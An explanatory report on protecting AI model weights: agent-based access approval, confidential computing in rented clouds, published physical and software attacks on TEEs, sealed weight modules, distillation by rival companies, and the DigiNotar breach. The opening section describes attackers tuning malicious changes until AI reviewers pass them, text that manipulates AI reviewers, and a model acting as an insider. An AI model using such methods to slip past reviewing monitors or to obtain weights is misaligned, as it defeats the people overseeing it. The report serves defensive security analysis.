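AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating software, now do much of the engineering work for which people used to request access. They can file requests faster than people can read them. If 100 agents each ask for access twice an hour, day and night, they produce 4,800 requests a day. At one minute each, reading them would take ten people eight hours a day. A company with that many requests will be tempted to let other agents approve them.

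*AI Security Priorities*, the July 2026 agenda, ranks permission frameworks for agents third in importance among the areas its experts considered. It proposes detailed permissions that follow a written policy and leave a record for auditors. The paper discloses that one of its authors co-founded a company that sells tools for overseeing agents, but the ranking came from more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts.

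Such a policy must first settle whose agent is making the request. If an engineer approves a request from their own agent, or the agent approves the engineer's, one person has effectively both made and approved the request. Each agent needs its own identity in the log, but the system should count an agent and whoever instructs it as one person.

Two agents with different owners are still a weaker check than two people if they run on the same model or similar ones, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each reviewer misses one malicious change in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same change one time in 100. But if the reviewers are copies of one model, and the second misses eight out of ten changes that the first missed, eight in 100 get past both. People who trained together share blind spots too, though probably fewer than two copies of the same model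 do.

An attacker with access to the same model as the reviewer, perhaps through its public service, can also test thousands of versions of a malicious change in private until one passes. Trying this with a human colleague would attract attention. Thiergart and colleagues warn of code containing text that manipulates AI reviewers, and text that works on one copy of a model will often work on another. Using models from different developers should reduce these shared weaknesses but won't eliminate them, because the models learn from much of the same public text. The insider may also be a model, in which case another copy of it would be the worst choice of approver.

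One existing rule would prohibit approval by agents alone. The Secure Controls Framework's *AI & Autonomous Technologies Separate Verification* (2026), an entry in a catalogue of security controls, requires at least two competent people to confirm AI-generated evidence before anyone acts on that evidence alone. Applying this rule to all 4,800 daily requests would double the reading and save no work.

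A more practical division is to let agents block requests for access to the weights but not approve them. An agent can check every request against its stated reason and block those that don't fit, and repetition won't make it less careful. If an attacker fools the agent, the request still goes to a person. The company can also reduce the number of requests by giving most agents tasks that never involve the weights, and reserve its human approvers for the few that do.

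## Can weights run in a cloud whose operator is not trusted?

AI developers run their models on accelerators, many of them rented from cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A developer can require two of its own engineers to approve access to the weights, but it cannot vet a cloud company's technicians or decide who supervises them.

Cloud companies usually divide a server into virtual machines, which behave like separate computers and may belong to different customers. A program called the hypervisor creates the virtual machines and divides the server's memory and processors among them. The cloud company controls the hypervisor, which can read the memory of any ordinary virtual machine, including any decrypted weights stored there.

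### Who can reach a customer's weights

| Who | How they could reach the weights | What normally prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Administrators | Through the hypervisor or the tools that manage it | The cloud company's access rules and logs |
| Technicians | By attaching equipment to a server | Guards, cameras, colleagues |
| Suppliers of chips and firmware (the software built into hardware) | By hiding malicious code in a product or an update | Signed firmware, inspection on delivery |
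| Executives, by choice or under a legal order | By instructing any of the people above | The law, the company's reputation, staff who refuse |
| Other customers | Through a flaw in the separation between virtual machines or networks | The cloud company's isolation of each customer |

Someone who copies raw memory can interpret it without the developer's software. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) explain in *CloakLM* that serving software keeps weights in large unbroken blocks and reads them in a regular order, which reveals where each layer begins and what shape it has. Their defence scrambles this arrangement and slows serving only slightly. They aim only to make theft harder, and they acknowledge that scrambling fails against anyone who controls the hypervisor.

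Some cloud companies restrict their own staff's access to customer data. Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that no employee can read a customer's data, and the security firm NCC Group reviewed the design in 2023. In their design guide *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), Anthropic and the AI security firm Pattern Labs cite Nitro as an example but warn that outsiders have difficulty verifying such controls. A customer who relies on them still has to trust the cloud company, but has better reason to do so.

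### Holding the key without controlling the machine

Cloud companies also sell key services that let a customer create a key, decide which machines may use it, and revoke it at any time. This protects well against a thief who copies an encrypted file from storage, but much less against the cloud company itself, which runs both the key service and the machine that decrypts the weights.

Encryption can fail to protect the weights even when the cloud company is honest. In an example from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, an attacker takes over a developer's administrator account at Amazon and finds the encrypted weights in storage. The attacker then edits the key's access policy and has the key service decrypt the weights, without needing to steal the key.

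The guide compares three places to put the key service:

| Location | Who could misuse it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud company's own key service | The cloud company, or anyone who takes over the developer's account | Few, which is why it is the most convenient |
| A machine the developer owns elsewhere | The developer's own staff, or someone who breaks into that machine | Building a secure key service and connecting it to the cloud over an outside network |
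| Inside the protected environment that runs the model | Someone who can break that environment | Keeping the key when the machine restarts |

Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that RAND's two highest security levels effectively require the key service to run inside the protected environment. Moving the service to the developer's building is not enough by itself, because the cloud company's machine must still receive the key to use the weights. The developer needs a way to find out what that machine will do with the key.

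### What a trusted execution environment adds

Cloud companies mostly offer TEEs as confidential virtual machines, which are isolated even from the machine's operator. They rely on processor features such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), each confidential virtual machine on AMD's processors has its own memory encryption key, which the hypervisor cannot obtain. The hardware is also meant to detect any attempt by the hypervisor to alter that memory. The hypervisor can still shut the virtual machine down at any time, so a TEE protects the weights' secrecy but does not guarantee that the service stays available.

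Remote attestation lets someone check from a distance that the protection is on. When the virtual machine starts, the hardware computes a hash of the virtual machine's software, called a measurement. It then signs a report containing the measurement, and a chain of certificates links the signature to the chip's manufacturer. If the measurement matches the hash of the software the developer approved, the developer knows what the remote machine is running.

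The developer now has to trust the chipmaker as well. Anyone who stole the chipmaker's signing keys could certify a fake chip, much as a thief with a certificate authority's key could certify a fake website. A government could also serve a legal order on the chipmaker instead of the cloud company.

The accelerators need protection too, because the weights spend nearly all their time there. NVIDIA's recent accelerators have a confidential mode that encrypts traffic to and from the processor and blocks outside access to the accelerator's memory. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) examined this mode on the H100 in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. The mode works only with a confidential virtual machine, so an attacker who breaks into the virtual machine also undermines the accelerator's protection. NVIDIA keeps most of the design closed, so Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct it from patents,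 public documents and intercepted messages between components. Because the design is closed, few outsiders can find its flaws before an attacker does.

Even in confidential mode, the weights sit unencrypted in the accelerator's memory. That memory is inside the chip's package, which an attacker would risk destroying by cutting it open. The main processor's memory is encrypted, but it sits on separate modules that a technician can reach. This difference matters for the physical attacks of 2025 and 2026.

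A large model also needs several accelerators working together. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that on NVIDIA's B300 systems, the customer can use attestation to verify the processor and each accelerator, but not yet the software and routing tables of the switches that connect the accelerators. The cloud company manages those switches. NVIDIA encrypts the traffic between its newer accelerators, which should limit what an altered switch could reveal, but the customer still has to trust switches it cannot fully verify.

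### Releasing the key to an approved machine

With attestation, a key service can refuse to release a key until a machine has proved what it is running. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes such a system, with the key service on the model owner's premises. Combined with some details from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, it works like this:

1. The developer builds and signs the virtual machine's software and encrypts the weights. It puts the data key in its own key service, with a policy that says when to release it.
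2. The encrypted weights arrive in the cloud company's storage, where nobody can read them.
3. The cloud company starts the developer's virtual machine on a server whose processor and accelerators are in confidential mode. The hardware measures the software as it starts.
4. A program called the verifier sends the virtual machine a fresh random number. The virtual machine collects signed evidence from the processor and the accelerators that includes this number, so an attacker cannot reuse an old answer.
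5. The verifier compares the evidence with the policy. It rejects unfamiliar software, unexpected firmware, a disabled security feature, a revoked certificate or an accelerator in the wrong state.
6. If everything matches, the key service encrypts the data key with a public key that the virtual machine has just created and included in its evidence. Only that virtual machine can decrypt it.
7. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in protected memory, sends them to the accelerators over an encrypted connection and starts answering requests.

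NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* adds that the system must "fail closed", meaning any mismatch stops the release. The system must also log every attestation and key release without recording weights, keys or customers' data.

Much of this resembles a root key ceremony, with a signed measurement in place of a numbered bag. It also suits model serving, because a server needs the key only when it loads the weights. If 10,000 servers each restart once a month, the key service releases the key about 330 times a day. Software can easily check that many requests, and a person could approve them in batches. For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline and connecting it only when a machine needs to load the weights.

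Attestation identifies the program but does not prove that it is harmless. If the approved software has a flaw that leaks weights, the verifier will still approve it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want every party to be able to read the source code and repeat the build, as Distrust advises for ceremony laptops. When the developer finds a flaw, it must also remove the old version from the policy. Otherwise an attacker can start the old version, which will still pass attestation, and exploit the flaw.

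Companies have begun to sell software for this. In September 2026, the confidential-computing company OPAQUE released an early version of its Weight Custody Manifest for developers to try.

### How much speed does it cost?

*AI Security Priorities* ranks confidential computing for weights and other sensitive components fourth in importance. Yet according to Jain and colleagues, most AI services run without it because it increases latency by roughly 10 to 20%.

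More recent measurements suggest that the slowdown is becoming a weak reason to leave confidential mode off. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same work with the mode on and off, using one server with eight NVIDIA B200 accelerators.

| Work | Slowdown in confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Serving a 229-billion-parameter model on four accelerators | About 1.5% |
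| Serving the same model on eight accelerators | About 3% |
| Serving on one accelerator with standard software | 35 to 39% |
| Serving on one accelerator with improved software and settings | Under 1% |
| Training on eight accelerators | 10 to 13% |

Confidential mode barely slows the arithmetic, and nearly all the delay comes from communication. In a test that imitated one step of text generation, the processor sent the accelerator about 181 separate instructions. Confidential mode adds a small delay to each one, which lengthened the step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When Asad and Grunseid bundled the instructions into one, the step took 2.5 milliseconds without confidential mode and 2.6 with it.

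A company whose service needs 100,000 accelerators would have to buy or rent about 3,000 more to offset a 3% slowdown, and about 54,000 more to offset a 35% slowdown. Few companies would pay for the latter. Most of the reduction from 35% to 3% comes from software changes that a capable developer could make.

Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential-computing company, so they have a reason to want low overhead figures, though they also publish the high ones. They tested a single server. A service that spreads one model over several servers must also protect the traffic between them, which they expect to be harder. They assumed the protection works and measured only its performance overhead.

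### Physical attacks with cheap equipment

In autumn 2025, researchers published the Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail attacks on TEEs. A fourth attack, DDRop, followed in September 2026. All four require someone to install a small device inside the server.

| Attack | Cost of equipment | Access needed | What the researchers exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | The server's motherboard | Protected data on Intel and AMD servers with an older type of memory |
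| WireTap | At most about $1,000 | The server's memory | Secrets protected by Intel's SGX, an older TEE, also with the older memory |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | The server's memory, plus control of its operating system | Intel's attestation keys, and signing keys inside an AMD confidential virtual machine, with current memory |
| DDRop | $159 in parts | One brief visit, plus control of the server's software | Protected memory and forged attestation on Intel's TDX; AMD's SEV-SNP is also affected |

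The figures for Battering RAM come from KU Leuven, whose researchers developed the attack with the University of Birmingham. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) reports that the devices for Battering RAM and WireTap cost between $50 and $1,000. TEE.fail takes about three minutes, according to Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025).

The forged attestations are the most serious result for weights. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel server, which let them sign false reports on any processor. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, and ran work on an unprotected accelerator while passing the attestation check.

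A thief could use this to get weights without attacking the accelerator that holds them. The thief's unprotected machine would present forged evidence, the key service would release the data key, and the thief could decrypt any copy of the weights encrypted under that key. The compromised processor could be outside the developer's data centre. If the key service accepts any genuine Intel chip, one second-hand server might be enough.

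Intel and AMD both responded to the TEE.fail attack by saying that they had never promised protection against physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) keeps the company's earlier position that such attacks are "out of scope". AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigations. However, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* announces fixes, some dated December 2025, for a different physical attack that the company also considers out of scope. The TEE.fail attack is harder to fix. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no update could change the memory encryption in its current processors.

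The chipmakers' position is consistent, but it seriously weakens the case for renting untrusted machines. Customers use TEEs largely to avoid having to trust the cloud company, which has physical access to every server. Chuang and colleagues advise TEE users to make sure they trust their cloud provider.

A hobbyist could afford any of these devices but could not enter a guarded data centre and take control of a server's software. A technician and an administrator working together could do both, and so could an executive who gave them orders. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) also mentions tampering during delivery and government-compelled access. So TEEs on current server processors help most against a remote intruder or a lone administrator, and much less against the cloud company as a whole. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's top two levels call for TEEs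 with protection against physical attacks, which neither Intel nor AMD offers for these processors. This is one argument for a device built only for weights.

### Knowing where the machine is

Attestation normally shows what a machine is running but not where it is. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on a related weakness found by researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. An attacker can let a customer verify a genuine server, then divert the connection to a compromised one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The flaw affected products including the system Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp. The equivalent failure for weights would be a key service that checks one machine and sends the key to another.

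Chuang and colleagues describe two remedies. The key service can require proof that the hardware is in a known cloud data centre, or it can accept only processors on a list. Several blockchain projects are adopting these methods. A list should be practical for a frontier developer, which rents large blocks of servers for long periods and could send its own staff to record the processors at installation. IANA does much the same when its witnesses check serial numbers. The list would stop a thief using their own second-hand server, but not someone with access to a listed server.

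### Software attacks, and how quickly fixes arrive

Other attacks don't require physical access to the server. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes one called Fabricked, which worked every time and could let a malicious cloud operator read and change the memory of AMD confidential virtual machines and forge their attestation reports.

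Two more attacks followed in November 2026. Mior, from ETH Zurich, has the same effects as Fabricked and succeeded in all 1,000 attempts, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). The attacker must control the hypervisor and the server's start-up firmware, and the researchers tested it on only one chip. Skyfall, from ETH Zurich and Google, requires control of the hypervisor. The researchers altered a test virtual machine to make its disk-encryption key easier to catch, then recovered the key. They say a real attacker could use another technique instead of altering the machine. A disk-encryption key does the same job as the data key for a set of weights, so this is close to the theft a developer would fear.

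AMD treats these as faults to fix, because SEV-SNP is supposed to keep out a malicious hypervisor. It lists some fixes dated August 12, and it planned to send server makers further firmware in November for Skyfall and in December for Mior. Server makers then have to pass the firmware on, and cloud companies have to install it, so many servers probably still lacked part of the protection in early December 2026.

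Attestation helps because it includes the firmware version, so a developer can refuse to release keys to servers without the fix. Refusing could take much of a rented fleet out of service for weeks. A developer that keeps serving customers from unpatched servers in the meantime is again relying on the cloud company's honesty.

### Does Anthropic's policy cover its cloud providers?

These questions became a public dispute in November 2025, when Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host Claude, as Amazon and Google already did. A critic argued that Anthropic was breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it guards increasingly dangerous models.

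For the models concerned, the policy then in force committed Anthropic to evaluate whether its measures made it "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". These attackers included criminal groups, "corporate espionage teams" and "internal employees", but not states that target Anthropic specifically or about ten other groups with comparable resources. An update on May 14, 2025 had also excluded "sophisticated" insiders, meaning those who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights.

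The critic argued that an executive at Amazon, Google or Microsoft could send in an espionage team, give it almost unlimited access to servers running Claude and alter the access logs. A competent team could then extract the weights. The policy covers such a team because it does not work for a state or for Anthropic, yet Anthropic probably could not stop it. The critic guessed that there was about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider such a theft worth the risk in the following year. The critic mainly objected that Anthropic had apparently not kept a promise, and did not think the hosting itself especially reckless.

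Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer replied that the company applied the same protections in its cloud partners' data centres as everywhere else, with no exceptions, but that he could not discuss particular partners. Another respondent from Anthropic's side said the policy did not cover the scenario, because the May update excluded sophisticated insiders and people at a partner company could be insiders. It later became clear that the exclusion meant people with authorised access to the weights. The policy still covered partner employees who could touch the machines but lacked that authorisation, and the second respondent thought Anthropic was highly protected against them. He did not know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls. He also could not explain why the policy referred to access to systems rather than weights, and said he would push for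 clearer wording.

The policy's wording partly supports each side. It lists "internal employees" separately from corporate espionage teams, which suggests that insiders are Anthropic's own staff. But it defines sophisticated insiders by their access to systems that process weights, and a data-centre technician has physical access to those systems. If authorisation is what counts, as Anthropic's side eventually said, then most of the cloud companies' staff are attackers the policy promised to resist, and the dispute is about whether the protections work.

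Outsiders cannot settle that. A defender of the cloud companies pointed to Amazon's Nitro and NCC Group's review, and argued that someone standing next to a server cannot necessarily read its contents. The critic answered that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of defeating it. The published attacks on Intel's and AMD's TEEs support the critic, but they do not show that anyone could extract Claude from a particular Amazon server. Anthropic could have avoided much of the argument by stating which groups in the data centre, from technicians to executives, it counted as attackers, regardless of who employed them.

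## Can weights be sealed in a device as keys are in an HSM?

A bank can keep an HSM in a rented data centre without having to trust the technicians there much, because opening the device destroys the keys. *AI Security Priorities* proposes a similar device for AI, the secure weight module. It would store a model's weights and run the model inside a tamper-resistant boundary, so it could take in prompts and return answers without the weights leaving the device.

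Nobody appears to have built a device that seals weights as an HSM seals keys. The agenda ranks the project eighth in importance but gives it a cost-effectiveness score of 0.03, compared with 2.29 for the top project, a public library of security advice.

### The parts of the module

The weights would sit in a write-once store, which the developer fills when installing the model and nobody can alter afterwards. Prompts, intermediate results and answers would go in a separate working memory. Fixed pathways would let the chip compute with the weights without copying them into working memory. If the chip multiplies a weight of 3 by an input of 2, it writes only the result, 6, to working memory.

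The chip would support only the operations a language model needs, with no general command for copying memory. An independent monitor would raise a fault if the chip did anything other than a valid operation. Traffic on shared wiring would run in fixed time slots, so that its timing reveals nothing about the weights.

| Part | Secure weight module | TEE on a general-purpose GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Weight store | Write-once | Ordinary accelerator memory, which programs can read and change |
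| Working memory | Separate from the weights | The same memory as the weights |
| Paths between them | Fixed in hardware | Whatever the approved program does |
| Interface | Inference requests, and perhaps a few other functions | Whatever the approved program offers |
| Tamper response | Sensors that trigger erasure, inside a hardened enclosure | Little protection, since chipmakers exclude physical attacks |
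| Attestation | Covers one device with a narrow purpose | Covers several chips and a lot of software |

The module's main advantage is that its security depends on fewer components. According to *AI Security Priorities*, even the best TEE systems depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one can expose the weights. If each component independently had a 1% chance of containing such a flaw, a system with 30 components would have about a 26% chance of at least one flaw, compared with about 3% for a system with three.

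A simpler device might also allow formal verification, a mathematical proof that no sequence of commands can move a weight to the output. The agenda describes such a proof as impractical for ordinary processors and only "potentially" easier for a dedicated chip.

### Why it is harder to build than an HSM

An HSM protects a few bytes with a fairly simple chip, but a weight module needs the equivalent of a full GPU inside its enclosure, and a frontier model needs several. If each chip holds 200 gigabytes, a one-terabyte model fills five, leaving no memory for customers' conversations.

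A recent accelerator can draw about a kilowatt, and the resulting heat must be removed. Cooling pipes and power cables must pass through the enclosure, and someone could try to insert a probe through any of the openings. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) identifies this as a research problem, since existing enclosures protect hardware that runs much cooler. It suggests studying enclosures for single devices, servers and whole racks.

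Sealing a whole rack would protect the links between chips but make repairs difficult. Suppose a rack holds 72 chips and each has a 5% chance of failing in a year. On average, a chip would fail every three months or so, and opening the rack to replace it would erase the whole model. The developer could build in spare chips or reload the weights after each repair. Sealing each chip separately would make repairs easier but expose the links between chips.

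If "write-once" means once in the life of the device, every model update needs new hardware. If the device can erase its store and accept another model, the developer needs rules about who can order that. Firmware updates also change the measurements used in attestation, so whoever checks the device needs to know which new measurements to accept. In a TEE, the chipmaker usually controls the underlying keys. A weight module might need a different arrangement, and the agenda does not specify who would hold its keys.

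A chip's power use and radio emissions vary slightly with the data it processes, and attackers can sometimes reconstruct secrets from these variations. A terabyte of weights would leak very slowly this way. But the module would probably encrypt the weights under one small key that it can erase in an emergency, as an HSM does, and that key could leak much faster.

FIPS 140-3, the standard for HSMs, does not explicitly cover state attackers, so the agenda calls for stricter specifications. It cites estimates from leading firms that tamper resistance against states would take 18 months to four years to develop, which would be January 2028 to July 2030 if work began in July 2026. The estimates come from a five-page chapter in a 2023 book on encryption technologies, whose author probably wasn't considering a rack of chips that each draw about a kilowatt. They also cover only tamper resistance,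 and the agenda describes the complete module as several years from production.

The agenda's target for lost performance is under 10%. According to the agenda, the accelerator's design is likely to limit speed more than the security features do, and this could be a much bigger problem. If commercial chips double in speed every two years and a module takes four years to design, the module will be a quarter as fast as competing chips when it is released, and a developer would need four times as many to get the same computing power.

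### Hardening ordinary accelerators

Thiergart and colleagues propose a less drastic approach in the SL5 draft, which is to keep general-purpose accelerators, which can also train models, and add protections to the chips. The "host" in their requirements is the server that controls the accelerator.

| Requirement | What it should prevent |
|---|---|
| An identity key built in during manufacture, and key storage that the host cannot reach | Fake accelerators and stolen keys |
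| Memory isolation controlled by the accelerator | A compromised host reading the weights |
| Encrypted links between chips | Someone tapping the connections |
| Signature checks on firmware and every program | Unauthorised code running on the accelerator |
| Tamper protection for the computing cores and memory | Someone probing the chip while the weights are readable |

The accelerator would block the host's access to its memory before decrypting anything, and encrypt the results before restoring access. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips fall short of this because their memory isolation and code checks depend on a TEE in the server's main processor. The cheap physical attacks of 2025 and 2026 targeted this kind of TEE. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, avoids this dependence by removing the main processor from the components the owner has to trust.

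Developers cannot add these features to chips they already own. Thiergart and colleagues urge them to approach chipmakers while new accelerators are still at the architecture stage, because security features take years to develop. The SL5 Task Force hopes to make its highest level achievable by 2028 or 2029, but its draft leaves open whether suitable accelerators will exist by then. Even a hardened accelerator would run any program the developer had signed, including a flawed one.

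### Chips with one model built in

The Toronto start-up Taalas builds a model's weights directly into a chip's circuits, so each chip runs only that model. Taalas chose this design for speed rather than security. The company's demonstration chip, the HC1, runs Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B at almost 17,000 tokens per second, according to a company figure in heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reported on August 6 that AMD has agreed to buy Taalas.

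A new model needs a new chip, but only two of the chip's more than 100 layers have to change, and Taalas estimates that getting a new design into manufacture takes about two months, according to CBINEWS's *AMD收购Taalas* (2026). *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) describes a research design that stores the weights in the three-dimensional layout of a chip's metal wires. The paper reports 5,555 times the throughput of an Nvidia H100 and a 112-fold cut in the cost of the masks, the stencils for printing the circuits.

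A chip with the weights built in doesn't need any command that reads them out, so an intruder on the network might have no way to copy them. Someone who stole the chip could use the model but could not easily duplicate it.

A well-equipped laboratory is a greater threat. It could strip the chip layer by layer and try to read the weights from the wiring, which cannot be erased when a sensor detects tampering. The manufacturer would also receive the weights, because the design files contain them, and would have to guard those files as carefully as the developer guards its own copy.

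Capacity is another obstacle. CBINEWS reports that Taalas's second chip is meant for models of around 20 billion parameters. At that capacity, a trillion-parameter model would need about 50 chips, and all of them would become obsolete when the developer replaced the model. The approach is better suited to a small model that will stay in use for years than to a frontier model.

### Why answers reveal more than signatures

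Even if a device never released any weights, customers would still receive the model's answers, and a competitor could train another model on those answers.

Cryptographers designed digital signatures to withstand the equivalent attack. They define security with a game in which the attacker chooses as many messages as they like, receives a valid signature on each, and wins by producing a valid signature on any new message. A scheme is secure if an attacker with realistic computing power has almost no chance of winning. For many schemes, cryptographers have proved that anyone who could win could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is too hard to solve in practice.

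In the same game with a language model, the attacker chooses prompts, collects the answers, and wins by answering a new prompt as well as the model does. Training another model on the answers is a good way to win. Unlike a signature, which doesn't help anyone sign a different message, a clear explanation of one programming error can help a model fix the next. The developer can't remove this property without making the answers less useful.

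A very simple model can reveal its exact weights. Suppose its output is the first weight times the first input, plus the second weight times the second input. A customer can get the first weight by entering 1 and 0, and the second by entering 0 and 1. Large models have many layers, and the steps between them block this direct calculation, but no one has proved that their answers reveal only a safe amount of information about the weights. *AI Security Priorities* notes that decades of research made HSM operations provably safe, and that nothing equivalent exists for AI inference.

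The agenda suggests limiting what the module returns. For instance, the module could give only the most likely tokens instead of a probability for every possible token. With 100,000 possible tokens and two bytes per probability, a full list takes 200,000 bytes per step, while naming one token takes about 17 bits. The module could also withhold the model's reasoning or add random noise. But honest customers may want to check the reasoning, and noise strong enough to spoil the answers as training data would probably spoil them for those customers too.

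### Copying on an industrial scale

According to the September 2026 advisory on distillation from the NSA, CISA and FBI, six Chinese companies have extracted billions of tokens from US models through millions of requests since at least late 2024. The agencies accuse Moonshot AI of using Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model, and Z.AI of taking billions of tokens from GPT-5.5. The companies allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk, used resellers to get around regional restrictions, and switched automatically to another route when a developer blocked them.

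The agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' strategy. They also call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the true cost of data obtained through distillation.

Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. It dates DeepSeek's copying for R1 and V3 to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but its list of source models includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did not release until late September 2025. The broader accusation may well be right, but the lists of copied models warrant some caution.

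A sealed module would not have prevented any of this, and an egress limit would have done little. Ten billion tokens are about 40 gigabytes of text, one twenty-fifth the size of a one-terabyte model, and they leave as ordinary answers to seemingly ordinary customers. The agencies recommend watching for unusual accounts, subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers, and sharing information between companies. The developer would have to do all this outside the module, where it can see who is asking and compare accounts.

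Still, distilling a model yields less than stealing its weights. Distillation shortens the work of building a model, but the copier needs its own chips and its own model to train. The new model also learns mainly what the copier thought to ask about. The agencies say DeepSeek targeted particular skills, such as legal tasks and reasoning. Someone with the weights gets all the model's abilities at once and can remove its refusals by fine-tuning. They can also privately generate unlimited training data for distillation, including the probabilities and reasoning that the developer withheld.

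The gap is widest for a model that a developer uses only internally, because outsiders cannot prompt it. Thiergart and colleagues count such a model's outputs among the assets to protect, since a rival who obtained them could use them for distillation.

### What would stay outside

Training and fine-tuning change the weights, so they cannot use a write-once store, and some researchers need to read the weights, which a sealed store prevents. All this work would have to stay in guarded enclaves like those in the SL5 draft. *AI Security Priorities* suggests developing TEEs for training and fine-tuning, though TEEs would protect those copies of the weights less strongly than a sealed module would.

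Suppose a developer has 200 clusters that serve a model and three that train and study it. Sealing the 200 still leaves three clusters from which a thief could copy the weights, and the thief needs only one. The developer benefits if it can guard three clusters much better than 203. It could keep those three in its own buildings, with its own staff, and put the sealed clusters in rented data centres, where it has less control over who can reach the machines.

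A sealed model would also be harder to repair. The agenda proposes that modules send out signed error reports and limited measurements that reveal nothing about the weights. If those didn't explain a fault, researchers would have to reproduce it on one of the unsealed copies.

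## What do compromised certificate authorities teach?

DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, kept its signing keys in HSMs. In July 2011 an intruder used those keys to sign at least 531 false certificates, apparently without extracting any of them. The company was bankrupt by late September. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a signing key stolen from Microsoft to read US officials' email, and investigators could not find out how they got it. Official reports describe both failures in enough detail to compare them with the custody of weights.

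### How the intruder reached DigiNotar's keys

The security company Fox-IT investigated the breach, first for DigiNotar and then for the Dutch government. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins et al., 2012) describes a network that followed good practice on paper. It had 24 segments, with public web servers in an outer zone, staff computers in an office zone, and the eight certificate servers in an inner zone with an HSM. The inner zone's equipment was in a room behind a hand scanner, a PIN and a double set of doors. But many of the 156 rules in the firewall between the segments made exceptions.

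Normally, two people approved each certificate request. Software on a certificate server then signed the certificate automatically if an authorised employee had activated the key by putting a smartcard in the HSM and entering a PIN.

On June 17, 2011, the intruder broke into two DigiNotar web servers that ran outdated software with known flaws. A file on one of them contained the password to a database in the office zone, which the intruder apparently reached next. By July 1 the intruder was operating servers in the inner zone by remote desktop, using connections disguised as ordinary web traffic. Fox-IT did not establish how the intruder entered that zone. *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011) reports that all the certificate servers accepted the same administrator login, with a password weak enough to crack by trying combinations.

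The intruder still needed the HSM to sign. Certificate authorities regularly publish signed lists of the certificates they have cancelled. DigiNotar had left many of its keys active so that its servers could sign these lists automatically. After eight days of experiments, the intruder got the first false certificate on July 10.

Fox-IT could rule out only one DigiNotar authority as a source of false certificates, the one for shop card payments. The intruder took over that authority's server too and used it to crack passwords, but the smartcard for its key had reportedly stayed in a vault throughout.

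### The certificate for Google

The false certificates carried 53 names, including those of Skype, the CIA and Mossad. The one known to have done serious harm covered every address ending in google.com. In August, attackers diverted Iranian users to false Google sites, most likely by planting false answers in DNS servers. The users' browsers accepted the certificate, so the attackers could collect passwords and read email.

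Many browsers check with the issuing authority whether a certificate is still valid. DigiNotar's system replied "good" to 654,313 of these requests about the Google certificate, from 298,140 internet addresses. About 95% of the addresses were in Iran, and most of the others that Fox-IT sampled belonged to services that hide a user's location. DigiNotar had no record of the certificate, but "good" was the normal reply for an unknown serial number under the standard at the time.

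The company had known about the break-in since July 19. Staff had restored a broken routine check that compared issued certificates with office records, and it revealed certificates that nobody had ordered. Staff revoked the ones they could find, and by the end of the month they thought the problem was over. But the intruder had deleted records, and the signing logs lacked the serial numbers needed to revoke certificates.

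On August 28 a Gmail user in Iran posted on a Google forum about a warning from Chrome, which ran an extra check on Google's own certificates. DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next evening.

### How browsers ended DigiNotar

Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) announced that Firefox would permanently stop trusting DigiNotar. The company had not told Mozilla about the breach for six weeks, even though some of the false certificates were for Mozilla's own add-ons site. The extent of the breach was still unknown. Microsoft also removed DigiNotar from the list of authorities that Windows trusts, according to US-CERT's *Fraudulent DigiNotar SSL Certificate* (2011).

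Deleting an authority from a browser's list of trusted authorities may not stop the browser from trusting its certificates, because another trusted authority may have vouched for it. Mozilla therefore had to add DigiNotar's certificates to a list that Firefox rejects (Mozilla security advisory, 2011).

The Dutch government, a DigiNotar customer, asked Mozilla to exempt the certificates that the company issued for public services, and Mozilla agreed. The government then audited DigiNotar and withdrew the request, according to a Mozilla statement reproduced on the software site Launchpad. On September 3 it publicly withdrew its trust in the company. The case occupied the national crisis organisation for two weeks, according to the Dutch inspectorate, Inspectie Veiligheid en Justitie. On September 20, a court declared DigiNotar bankrupt, 23 days after the forum post.

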